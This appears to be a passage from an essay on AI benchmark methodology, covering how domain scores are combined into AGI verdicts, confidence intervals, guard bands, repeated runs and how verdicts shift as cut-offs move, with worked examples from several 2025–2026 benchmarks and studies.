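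Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Their ordinary averages are 27% and 58%, respectively (his ordinary average for GPT-5 is one percentage point higher than that of Hendrycks and colleagues).

The objection is sound, but the new scores depend on a constant that nothing about GPT-5 determines. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With ten domains, making the constant a thousand times smaller would halve this figure, and making it a thousand times larger would double it. The average over all values of p depends less on the constant, but a single zero still lowers it sharply. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get about 38%, compared with an ordinary average of 90%.

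Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a different test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because the same model would have scored higher on either test if the test's makers had chosen easier tasks.

System X would pass a threshold of 0.80 even under Fourati's stricter averages, with a geometric mean of 0.806 and a result of 0.801 for p = −1. These averages penalise a missing ability severely but a moderate weakness only slightly, so they can't replace a minimum score if 0.65 on C is too low for the purpose.

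Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that can't retain anything lacks something essential to intelligence. He suggests basing the weights partly on how closely each ability is tied to general intelligence in humans and, as an illustration, assigns 14% to reasoning, 13% to mathematics and 6% to speed.

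However, his set gives long-term memory storage a weight of only 7%, down from 10%. His weights raise GPT-5's score in the table above from 57% to about 64%, even though missing memory was his main example of what equal weights overlook. Changing the weights can't solve this problem while the score remains a weighted average, because a system without memory loses only memory's share of the total.

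Reynolds also notes that the theory behind the ten domains treats memory storage and retrieval as one broad ability, which he and Hendrycks and colleagues split in two. Because the ten domains are weighted equally, memory counts for 20% of the total score. Merging the two memory domains and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would give GPT-5 61% and GPT-4 28%. The double counting lowered GPT-5's score by about four points, which is small compared with its 30-point lead over GPT-4.

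He also objects that a single test can't show whether an ability lasts. A model might appear to remember a user's preferences because they are still in the text it is processing, but forget them in a new session. He proposes testing again after 24 hours, three days and a week, without the earlier text. This would improve the indicator, which a rule for combining indicators can't do.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They describe their weights as one of many possible choices, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total. They also say that giving a model very long texts to work from can partly make up for missing long-term memory, but that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If that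 is right, strengths can offset this weakness on short tasks but not on long ones, and no single value of p would suit both.

The best defence of averaging the ten domain scores is that only an average of 100% counts as AGI. A system can reach 100% only with full marks in every domain, so the verdict rule is "pass all ten", and strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. The average only describes how far a system still has to go. Fourati's criticism applies to that description, because 57% sounds like more than halfway to AGI, but it doesn't affect the verdict.

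Whether AGI has arrived can depend on how many indicators a definition requires a system to pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds under a definition based on task performance but not under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The claim doesn't specify how many tasks count as "many" (the k in an "at least k of n" rule), so people who agree on every score can still disagree about the verdict.

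Requiring full marks in every domain would probably exclude many well-educated adults. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which includes keeping a beat and judging musical notes as well as mathematics. If well-educated adults each had a 90% chance of full marks in each of the ten domains, independently, only 35% would qualify as generally intelligent. Giving the tests to a sample of these adults would show whether the rule is stricter than the definition it is supposed to represent.

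## Handling scores too close to the cut-off

System X passed indicator B by solving 61 of 100 tasks, when it needed 60. If the makers had written 100 other tasks of the same kind, X might have solved 57 or 66 without being any better or worse. This chance variation, known as sampling error, matters little when a score is far from the cut-off, but it can determine whether a system passes when the score is close. Anthropic's AI research tests of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, produced both narrow passes and narrow misses.

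### How far a score can be off by chance

The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For X on indicator B, the standard error is √(0.61 × 0.39/100) = 0.049, or about 4.9 tasks. Many evaluators get a 95% confidence interval by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which here gives 51.4 to 70.6.

This shortcut is unreliable when there are few tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results with a known success rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The shortcut fails completely when a system solves 20 tasks out of 20, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width, as if the system could never fail a task.

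Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For X on B, it runs from about 51 to 70, so the choice of formula makes little difference there. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards agency, also gives a one-sided version for people who only want to know whether the true rate is above some value. It uses z = 1.645.

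| Indicator | Cut-off | X's score | 95% interval | Chance of passing again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 73 | 64 to 81 | 0.95 |
| B | 60 | 61 | 51 to 70 | 0.62 |
| C | 53 | 44 | 35 to 54 | 0.04 |
| D | 71 | 74 | 65 to 82 | 0.79 |
| E | 65 | 67 | 57 to 75 | 0.70 |

All five intervals contain the cut-off, even on A, which X passed by 7 tasks, and C, which it failed by 9.

The intervals are too narrow if the tasks aren't independent. Suppose the 100 tasks on B are really 20 documents with five questions each, and results on the same document have a correlation of 0.5. The tasks then give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and X's interval widens to between 44 and 76. This effect can be large. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) studied how language models reason in games, and many of its trials shared a game, a prompt and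 a history of earlier moves. Allowing for this widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1.

### Whether System X would pass again

For the last column of the table, we assume that X's true success rates equal its scores and that it takes the benchmark again with new tasks. On B, for example, a system that solves each task with probability 0.61 has a 62% chance of solving at least 60 out of 100.

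X can earn the overall pass again in two ways. It can pass A, B, D and E, whatever happens on C, with probability

0.95 × 0.62 × 0.79 × 0.70 = 0.33.

It can also pass C and exactly three of the others, with probability 0.04 × 0.44 ≈ 0.02. So its overall chance of passing is only about 35%.

This assumes that X's luck on one indicator is independent of its luck on the others. If X had the same luck on every indicator, its chance of passing overall would be 62%, because it would pass overall whenever it passed B. The true chance is probably between these two figures.

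The calculation assumes that X deserves to pass, because its true rates reach four of the five cut-offs, and X still fails about two times in three. The 35% is therefore not the probability that X deserves to pass. System Y, which fell one task short on every indicator, would pass overall about 14% of the time if its true rates equalled its scores. Anyone who saw four passes for X and none for Y would probably have expected these two probabilities to differ much more.

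These figures would change if X took the same 100 tasks again. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider range of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to choose. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

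Suppose X always solves 50 of the tasks on B, never solves 28, and solves each of the other 22 half the time. It still averages 61, but only its results on those 22 tasks can change from one run to the next. The standard error therefore falls from 4.9 tasks to 2.3, and X's chance of passing B again rises from 62% to 74%. The smaller error is the right one for predicting a rerun, while the larger one is right for a claim about the kind of work that B represents.

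### Who bears the risk of a mistake

Factories and laboratories face the same problem when they check whether a product meets a limit. The standard guide, JCGM 106, is available from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It describes several rules, which differ mainly in who suffers from measurement errors.

The simplest rule is to compare the measured value directly with the limit, as the invented benchmark does. The guide calls this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because the producer and the user both accept the consequences of mistakes. If the measured value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%. People who use this rule therefore usually agree beforehand on how uncertain the measurement may be. A benchmark could do the same by setting a minimum number of tasks.

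If wrong passes are worse than wrong fails, the makers can add a guard band, a margin above the cut-off that a system must also clear. To keep the chance of a wrong pass on B to about 5%, the guard band should be

1.645 × √(0.60 × 0.40/100) = 0.081,

or about 8 tasks. That puts the limit at 68.1, so a system would need 69. With guard bands calculated in the same way, the scores needed on A, C, D and E would be 74, 62, 79 and 73, and X would pass nothing.

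Guard bands would protect users from some quite likely mistakes. For example, a system that easily passes A, D and E but has true rates just below the cut-offs on B and C should fail overall. It would pass about 79% of the time without guard bands and about 8% of the time with them.

Guard bands would put the developers of good systems at a disadvantage, because those systems would fail more often. Someone with exactly the experts' average success rates would almost always pass the original benchmark, but only about 75% of the time with guard bands. One industrial standard has an even stricter default, a guard band of two standard errors, which limits the chance of a wrong pass to 2.3%. On B, this would raise the limit to 69.8, almost the experts' average of 70, so someone performing at that average would fail nearly half the time.

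Sometimes the margin should be on the other side. Police don't want to fine drivers who were within the speed limit, so they need strong evidence that a driver was over it. In an example from OIML, a radar's standard uncertainty is 2% of the measured speed, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding. If the limit is 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only if the radar shows at least 107 km/h. The public bears the risk, because some drivers who were speeding will escape a fine.

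When a pass means danger, benchmark makers should put the guard band below the cut-off. If B measured the ability to attack computer networks and a pass triggered safeguards, a guard band above the cut-off would make it easier for a dangerous model to avoid them. The developer should subtract the 8 tasks and add safeguards at a score of 52 or more. A model with a true rate of 60% would then avoid safeguards only about 4% of the time. The developer and its customers would bear the risk of unnecessary safeguards.

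### A verdict of "undecided"

The makers could also withhold a verdict when the evidence is too weak, as *AusClinBench* does when the confidence interval contains the cut-off. Under that rule, X would get no verdict on any of the five indicators.

To combine such results, the makers can check whether the undecided indicators could change the overall verdict. Under the four-of-five rule, a system passes if it has at least four clear passes and fails if it has at least two clear fails. A system with three clear passes, one clear fail and one undecided indicator is undecided overall, so the makers need to do further tests only on the undecided indicator.

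Calling X undecided is more honest than passing it, but a hospital still has to decide whether to use the system. If it waits for a clear pass before using a system, it has in effect adopted a guard band above the cut-off, and the developer bears the risk. If it keeps using a system until there is a clear fail, patients bear the risk. The benchmark's makers should therefore say what people should do while a verdict is undecided, based on which mistake would be worse.

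### More tasks and repeated runs

More tasks reduce the risk for both sides, and the evaluators pay for this. If X's success rate stayed the same, the number of tasks needed to show that it is above the cut-off, with the same 5% one-sided error as before, would be

1.645² × p(1 − p)/d²,

where d is the distance between the success rate and the cut-off. On A, where d is 0.07, about 110 tasks would be enough. D would need about 580 and E about 1,500. B would need about 6,400, because d is only 0.01. Even this is optimistic. A system with a true rate of 61% would score below 61% on about half of all such tests, and for a 90% chance of showing that it is above 60%, the makers would need about 20,500 tasks.

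Few benchmark makers could write that many good tasks, and a system that scores 61% is hardly more useful than one that scores 60%. A more realistic aim would be to narrow the guard band. With 400 tasks, it would shrink from about 8 percentage points to 4.

Running the same tasks several times is usually cheaper than writing new ones, and it shows how unstable single runs can be. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was zero.

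An agent built on the Devstral-2 model averaged 63.5% across runs, with scores from 61.8% to 65.0%, so it would have passed a 63% cut-off in some runs and failed it in others. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, while the standard error for 500 tasks at that success rate is about 2.2 points. Variation between runs therefore accounted for about a quarter of the total variance, and the rest came from the choice of tasks. Even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error only to about 1.9 points.

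The same limit applies to X on B. If results on 22 of the tasks change from run to run, five runs reduce the standard error for new tasks from 4.9 to 4.4, and unlimited runs reduce it only to 4.3. Repeated runs help more when a system answers the same question inconsistently. NIST describes two sets of questions on which the tested models averaged about 83%, one about tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Extra runs would therefore be more useful for the logic set, and extra questions for the table set.

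Results on individual tasks can change a lot between runs while the total stays fairly stable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran 108 professional tasks five times with each of five agents and sorted every result into pass, partial or fail. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks changed category between runs. In the example for B, although about 21 of the 100 tasks would have mixed results over five runs, the total would have a standard deviation of only 2.3 tasks. The instability matters more to someone who needs one particular task done than to someone who wants an average.

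Benchmark makers also have to say how they will combine the runs. Another agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had an average success rate of 34.4%, but it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. With a cut-off of 40%, it would pass only on the at-least-once measure. The average is the natural choice for a system that gets one attempt, while success in all five attempts is a better measure for work where each task must succeed every time.

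Developers shouldn't be able to repeat the whole benchmark until they get a pass. With a 35% chance each time, X would have a 73% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and an 88% chance in five. The evaluators can prevent this by fixing the number of runs beforehand and averaging the scores from all of them.

Adding tasks or runs will not correct an error that affects every result in the same direction. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that a model's score can shift systematically with the wording of the questions, the settings and the surrounding prompt. Benchmark makers usually write each question only one way. If X does badly because of an odd instruction that appears in every task, 6,400 tasks with that instruction will give a very narrow interval around the wrong number. Testing several wordings would at least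 show whether this is happening.

### When the cut-off is uncertain too

The cut-off of 60 on B depends on the experts' measured average of 70, and X would fail if their true average were above 71.25. If the makers tested five experts on B and the experts' scores were as spread out as on A, the standard error of their average would be 10.8/√5, or 4.8 tasks, so an error of 1.25 tasks would be ordinary.

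When two independent measurements are uncertain, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The cut-off moves by 0.8 tasks for every task in the experts' average, so its standard error is 0.8 × 4.8, or about 3.9. X's own score has a standard error of 4.9, which gives

√(4.9² + 3.9²) = 6.3.

X passed by 1 task, and the 95% interval for that margin runs from about −11 to 13. A guard band that allowed for both errors would be about 10 tasks instead of 8. The interval and the guard band both ignore the small error in the trivial program's score, and both are probably still too narrow, because five experts give only a rough idea of how much experts vary.

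The two errors won't be fully independent if X and the experts attempt the same tasks. If the makers happened to choose an easy set, X would score higher, but the experts probably would too, which would raise the cut-off and cancel out some of the luck. The makers can account for this by calculating the standard error from the task-by-task differences between X and the experts. The luck wouldn't cancel out in this way if the cut-off came from an older set of tasks.

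An error in the experts' average also shifts the cut-off for every system that takes the benchmark, and rerunning X can't reveal it. If the average is too low, the cut-off is too easy and users bear most of the risk, while developers bear it if the average is too high. The only real remedy is to test more experts. The makers could instead fix the cut-off at 60 whatever experts score, so that uncertainty about experts no longer matters. But a pass would then show only that a system solves at least 60% of such tasks, and the makers couldn't describe it as coming close to expert performance.

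### AusClinBench's undecided verdict

Daniel Epstein, a general practitioner, reported both the verdict rule for his Australian benchmark, *AusClinBench*, and how he changed it. The benchmark tests models on matters such as which medicines the government subsidises, what doctors may bill for, and when patients should get vaccines. Epstein wrote his plan on 10 July 2026, before he ran any model. He planned to test whether the leading model could clear a cut-off of 90%, and he fixed the three possible outcomes. If the result was undecided, he would add more questions.

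Epstein tested ten models in July against a 90% cut-off. The leader's whole interval lay below it, so the verdict was that models failed. In September he added stronger models, and on 7 September, after seeing results from them, he raised the cut-off to 95%. He argued that an error rate of one in ten is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine, and that one in twenty was the least demanding standard he would defend. He describes the 95% as his own judgement. In the October release, GPT-6 Astra Pro's interval, 87.1% to 96.0%, contained the old cut-off of 90%.

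He also acknowledges that the change made it easier to conclude that models fail and harder to conclude that they pass. The Wilson formula gives the size of both effects, and the table lists the numbers of correct answers out of 137 that lead to each verdict.

| Cut-off | Models fail | Undecided | Models pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 116 or fewer | 117 to 130 | 131 or more |
| 95% | 125 or fewer | 126 to 135 | 136 or 137 |

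With 127 correct answers, GPT-6 Astra Pro neither passes nor fails under either cut-off, so Epstein is right that the change didn't produce a verdict. However, the model was 11 answers away from a fail under the old cut-off and is only 2 away under the new one.

That difference matters because the answer key may contain mistakes. Epstein wrote it alone, and nobody has reviewed it independently. One answer, about how long to treat patients who have had acute rheumatic fever, came from a 2017 article that newer guidelines had replaced. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current duration and were marked wrong. Correcting the key raised the leader's score from 126 to 127. If two of those 127 correct answers were actually wrong, the verdict would become "models fail". The confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the key or variation between runs. Epstein has only one repeat run, of a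 single model, in which 2.8% of the results changed.

His reason for choosing 95% doesn't depend on any model's score, so he could have given it in July. Because he gave it in September, readers have to consider whether the results influenced him. He discloses that the project would have continued if the verdict had been "models fail", and that his consultancy could benefit from the attention the benchmark attracts. A rule for changing cut-offs, agreed before the first run, would have made his choice easier to judge.

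If GPT-6 Astra Pro kept scoring 92.7%, about 350 questions would be enough to put its whole interval below 95%. But the rule sets no maximum number of questions, and checking for a verdict after every new batch increases the chance of a false one. If a model's true rate is exactly at the cut-off, checking once with a 95% interval gives a false verdict about 5% of the time, while checking five times, after equal batches, gives at least one about 14% of the time. Epstein could avoid this by choosing the final number of questions now and checking only when he has them all.

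The rule also tests whichever model scored highest, and the highest of 28 scores is more likely than the others to be inflated by luck. The effect is probably modest here, because only one other model, GPT-6 Astra with 92.0%, came close. Testing the leader again on new questions would remove it. A bigger gap is that nobody has given the questions to practising doctors. If they averaged 85%, a model could outscore most doctors on the rules and still clearly fail the 95% threshold.

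## Testing how far one cut-off can move

When Epstein moved the cut-off of *AusClinBench* from 90% to 95%, the verdict stayed "undecided". Benchmark makers can test this deliberately by recomputing a verdict at every cut-off they could justify. The cut-off at which the verdict changes is called the break-even value.

### Finding the break-even value

The makers should write down the range of cut-offs they think defensible, with a reason for each end, before they see any system's score. They can then recompute the verdict across that range and publish the break-even value, along with its distance from their chosen cut-off.

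The contrasting groups on indicator A of the invented benchmark supported f = 0.79 if a wrong pass and a wrong fail are equally bad, and f = 0.87 if a wrong pass is three times as bad. If the makers can't decide between these views and have no better evidence for the other indicators, 0.79 to 0.87 is a defensible range for all five. Their choice of 0.8 is near the lenient end of that range.

Under a rule that requires four passes, the break-even value of f is the system's fourth-highest anchored fraction, so finding it takes no trial and error. System X's fractions are 0.90, 0.84, 0.84, 0.82 and 0.65, so X passes overall as long as f is at most 0.82. That is only 0.02 above the chosen value, a difference of one task on indicator B. X passes at the lower end of the range for f and fails at the upper end, so the makers should report that its verdict depends on how bad a wrong pass is.

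The same method works for a uniform cut-off, using raw scores. X's fourth-highest score is 61, so X passes at any uniform cut-off up to 61%. At 60%, X would also be one task from failing, again because of B.

System Y, which fell one task short on every indicator, has a break-even value of 0.78. The next table compares the two systems at five values of f.

| f | Indicators X passes | Verdict for X | Indicators Y passes | Verdict for Y |
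|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | pass | 5 | pass |
| 0.75 | 4 | pass | 5 | pass |
| 0.80 | 4 | pass | 0 | fail |
| 0.85 | 1 | fail | 0 | fail |
| 0.90 | 1 | fail | 0 | fail |

At a cut-off of 0.75, Y passes more indicators than X, but at 0.80 it passes none. The verdict for X doesn't change between those two values, so anyone who checked only X would miss the change in Y.

The makers can also move the cut-off on one indicator and keep the other four fixed. X's overall pass is most sensitive to the cut-off on B and unaffected by the cut-off on C. If the makers can test more experts on only one indicator, they should choose B.

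### Pass rates, rankings and verdicts in EverydayBench

Moving a cut-off can have quite different effects on the share of passes, the order of the systems and the verdict on each system. Huang and colleagues tested the effects on the share of passes and the order of the systems for EverydayBench, where a task passes if its overall score reaches 85% and no part scores below 3 out of 5. They recomputed the results of 1,463 runs, covering 19 combinations of agent software and model, at cut-offs from 75% to 95%.

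The last row of the table adds a verdict that EverydayBench doesn't use, under which a system is good enough if it passes at least half of its tasks. The rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs that pass | 53.86% | 44.09% | 31.72% | 18.39% | 7.38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.71% | 75.32% | 54.55% | 33.77% | 11.69% |
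| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.82% | 74.03% | 54.55% | 33.77% | 15.58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.03% | 67.53% | 49.35% | 33.77% | 10.39% |
| Rank correlation with the 85% ranking | 0.974 | 0.979 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.868 |
| Systems that pass at least half their tasks | 11 of 19 | 7 of 19 | 2 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The pass rate depends heavily on the cut-off. About a quarter of runs pass at 80% but not at 90%, so a claim like "agents complete a third of everyday requests" means little without the cut-off.

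The cut-offs also represent different standards of work. An overall score of 80% is an average of 4 out of 5, and 85% is an average of 4.25, so work that scores 4 on every part passes at 80% and fails at 85%. At 95%, a task with four equally weighted parts passes only if at least three get full marks. That is a harsh standard even for the best systems. In a group of four high-scoring combinations, 57% of the parts fell short of full marks, although most of those lost only one point.

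The ranking changes much less, at least up to 90%. Huang and colleagues point out that either Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1 has the highest pass rate at every cut-off, but they don't mention that GPT-6 Astra ties with both at 90%. Opus 5.5 leads alone at 75% and 80%. Fable 5.1 leads alone at 95%, where it passed 12 of its 77 tasks, compared with 10 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9 for Opus 5.5. A difference of two or three tasks could easily be sampling error.

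A correlation as high as 0.942 across 19 systems can also hide large changes between particular pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, running in the same agent software, each pass 48 tasks at the 75% cut-off, but at 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol passes 23 and GPT-6 Luna passes 11. Someone choosing between these models needs to know which standard the work has to meet.

The invented verdict is the least stable of the three results. Eleven systems pass at least half their tasks with a cut-off of 75%, but only two do with 85%, even though the rankings are almost the same. A company can therefore mostly ignore the choice between 75% and 85% if it wants the best available agent, but not if it wants to know whether any agent is good enough.

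Dropping the cut-off and ranking by average score changes the ranking more than moving the cut-off from 85% to 75% does. The correlation between the average score and the pass rate at 85% is 0.902. GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code software comes 17th by average score but 8th by pass rate. It evidently does some tasks well and others very badly, and the pass rate counts a very bad result the same as a near miss.

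Huang and colleagues varied the minimum for each part while keeping the overall cut-off at 85%. Removing the minimum of 3 let only five more runs pass and raised the pass rate to 32.06%. Raising the minimum to 4 lowered the pass rate to 28.78%. The ranking hardly changed in either case.

The minimum of 3 has so little effect because the high overall cut-off already excludes most runs with a very weak part. With four equally weighted parts, a run that scores 2 on one part needs full marks on the other three to reach 85%. The minimum would probably exclude more runs if the overall cut-off were 75%, because a run with one part at 2 could then lose marks on other parts and still reach the cut-off. Testing for this requires changing both cut-offs together.

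The test with a minimum of 4 also shows how often half-finished parts get through. Of the 464 runs that passed under the original rule, 43 (about one in 11) had at least one part at 3, meaning partial fulfilment, such as a half-finished budget. The minimum of 3 is too low for a user who can't accept that, even if it has little effect on the ranking.

### Reliability as a cut-off in METR's time horizons

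METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each task, then fits a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. METR also publishes horizons at 80%, so readers can see which results depend on the chosen rate.

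In METR's 2025 paper on long software tasks, the tasks that models could complete with 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as those they could complete with 50% success, but both lengths had been doubling about every seven months. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore greatly reduced the estimate of how long a task a model can handle, but didn't change the finding that this length grows exponentially.

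The choice can also change which model comes first. In late 2025, METR estimated these horizons for two models that newer ones have since overtaken:

| Model | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Opus 4.5 leads clearly at 50% and trails slightly at 80%, because its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. METR uses a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. With that curve, the break-even value for the ranking is a success rate of about 75%, where both models' horizons are about 46 minutes. This value is only approximate, because the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

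Both models would qualify for a company's hour-long tasks if it required a 50% success rate, but neither would if it required 80%. A 50% rate may be enough if people check every result and failures do little harm, but even 80% may be too low for unattended work.

### Two studies that publish where their verdicts change

In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) give a range for nearly every cut-off they use. They tested Laya, a small neural network that reads a text and chooses among written answers, and compared the released version with one they had trained further. Most of the twenty tests could end in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. In many of them, the network passes if its whole 95% interval is on the right side of the cut-off, and fails if its measured score is on the wrong side.

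A test that can end in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result has two break-even values, the cut-offs at which its result changes. One test requires Laya to keep at least 90% of its accuracy when the number of possible answers rises from two to twelve. The released version kept 77%, with an interval from 72% to 82%, so it failed. The result would become inconclusive if the cut-off were lowered to 77%, and a pass if it were lowered to 72%. Khan and colleagues call 90% a round number, but its exact value hardly matters here, because few people who thought 90% reasonable would accept 77%.

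Other verdicts are much closer to changing.

| Test | Cut-off | Measured result | The pass holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further-trained version keeps its accuracy with twelve answers | at least 90% | 94% | cut-offs up to 91% |
| Reordering the answers changes few results (further-trained version) | at most 15% | 10.7% | cut-offs of 14.4% or more |
| A trend predicts accuracy with 24 answers (released version) | within 5 points | 1.0 point off | margins of 4.9 points or more |
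| A second language model agrees with the answer key | at least 90% | 94.4% | cut-offs up to 90.2% |

Khan and colleagues warn readers to treat three verdicts as unsettled, including the one on the trend. They leave out the verdict on the answer key, although its cut-off could rise by only 0.2 points before the pass became inconclusive. The answer key is arguably the most important item here, because most of the accuracy figures depend on it. Their table of ranges is more useful than their warning, because readers can use it to find such cases themselves.

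Some tests have two cut-offs. Further training counts as helping with a new kind of question only if the gain is at least 5 points and the p-value is below 0.01. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.) The gain was 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.541. This result would pass only if the required gain were lowered to 1.5 points and the p-value cut-off raised above 0.541, which nobody would defend.

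Khan and colleagues nevertheless call the cut-offs "the weakest part" of the first version of their work. If a network fails a 90% requirement at 12 answers, a user still doesn't know what accuracy to expect at 13 or 35. They therefore kept the twenty tests as a second part and made their main result a formula for how accuracy falls as the number of answers increases.

Lu and Yan (2026) applied a cut-off to a broader claim in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*. They studied programs that look for unusual graphs, such as molecules with an abnormal structure, after training only on normal ones. They asked whether these programs detect a structural change that leaves a graph's size the same, such as a ring of six atoms becoming a ring of four with a short chain attached.

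Lu and Yan scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random abnormal graph as more unusual than a random normal one, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They counted a detector as "blind" to a kind of change if it averaged 60 or less. Eight detectors and six kinds of change made 48 pairs, 24 of which involved real molecules. Before running these detectors on the changed graphs, they fixed the cut-off of 60 and three conditions for concluding that blindness is widespread.

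| Cut-off for "blind" | Blind pairs (at least 75% needed) | Blind molecular pairs (at least 60% needed) | Detectors blind to most molecular changes (at least 5 needed) | Conclusion holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5 | 54.2% | 37.5% | 4 | no |
| 55 | 66.7% | 54.2% | 6 | no |
| 57.5 | 77.1% | 66.7% | 6 | yes |
| 60 | 81.2% | 75.0% | 6 | yes |
| 70 | 91.7% | 87.5% | 7 | yes |

Lu and Yan's conclusion holds at every cut-off they tried from 57.5 to 70 and fails at 55 and below. They attribute the failure at 55 to the molecular pairs, but the share of all pairs that count as blind also misses its target there. Based on their scores for the individual detectors, the exact break-even cut-off is 57.1, where 36 of the 48 pairs and 15 of the 24 molecular pairs count as blind.

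The part of the 57.5 to 70 range above 60 does not test the conclusion. Raising the cut-off can only make more pairs count as blind, so a conclusion that holds at 60 must also hold at 70, and even at 100. The only informative figure is the 2.9-point gap between 60 and the break-even value. Someone who thinks a score of 57 shows weak detection would reject the conclusion as Lu and Yan defined it, but would still have to accept that two-thirds of the pairs scored 55 or less, which is close to chance.

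### How a stable result can mislead

The range tested should be as wide as the disagreement among people who have thought about the question, because a result will look stable if the range is narrow enough. On the invented benchmark, changing f from 0.80 to 0.79 or 0.81 moves each cut-off by less than one task and leaves both verdicts unchanged, but this doesn't show that X's pass is secure. In the study of dental exams, two panels of specialists set cut-offs of 49% and 66% for the same questions, so a range of two percentage points either way would have been far too narrow.

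A narrow range is harder to define when the cut-off is a small whole number. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out people's interests from the videos they watch and like. For example, an interest can count as verified if the model cites at least two deliberate actions, such as likes, or at least three videos the person watched for a long time. Fostiropoulos and colleagues report that the ranking of models stays stable when each of these thresholds moves by one. A change of one is the smallest possible, but lowering the threshold from two likes to one halves the evidence required.

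The paper describes the thresholds as the minimum evidence that a recommendation system would need before acting on an interest. For a company with such a system, the number of interests each model can support with enough evidence matters more than the ranking. That number could fall sharply for every model without changing their order.

When a model's instructions state the cut-off, evaluators have to run the model again at each new value. Fostiropoulos and colleagues state their evidence requirements in the models' instructions. A model told to cite three videos may stop at three, even if it could have found five. If evaluators raised the requirement to four and rescored the old answers, the model would fail even though it had followed its instructions.

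A range chosen after the results is easy to abuse. Once the makers know that X's break-even value is 0.82, they can call 0.70 to 0.80 the reasonable range and report that X passes throughout, while a critic can choose 0.83 to 0.90 and report that it always fails. Lu and Yan fixed their cut-off in advance but added the other values later, in an analysis they label post hoc. The late choice does little harm here because they also publish the values at which their conclusion fails. Publishing the break-even value protects against abuse in the same way, since readers can compare it with their own range.

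When a result depends on several cut-offs, moving them one at a time can make it look more stable than it is. *Position* (Oh, 2026) examines claims that one model is better than another because its average score is higher. It calls a comparison fragile if the apparent winner fails any of three tests: its lead must be large relative to the lead's variation across tasks, it must win on more than 60% of tasks, and it must keep its lead when up to a fifth of the tasks are removed. When Oh varied each cut-off in turn on a benchmark of 57 school and professional subjects, the failure rates of the individual tests changed substantially, but the share of fragile comparisons stayed above 30%.

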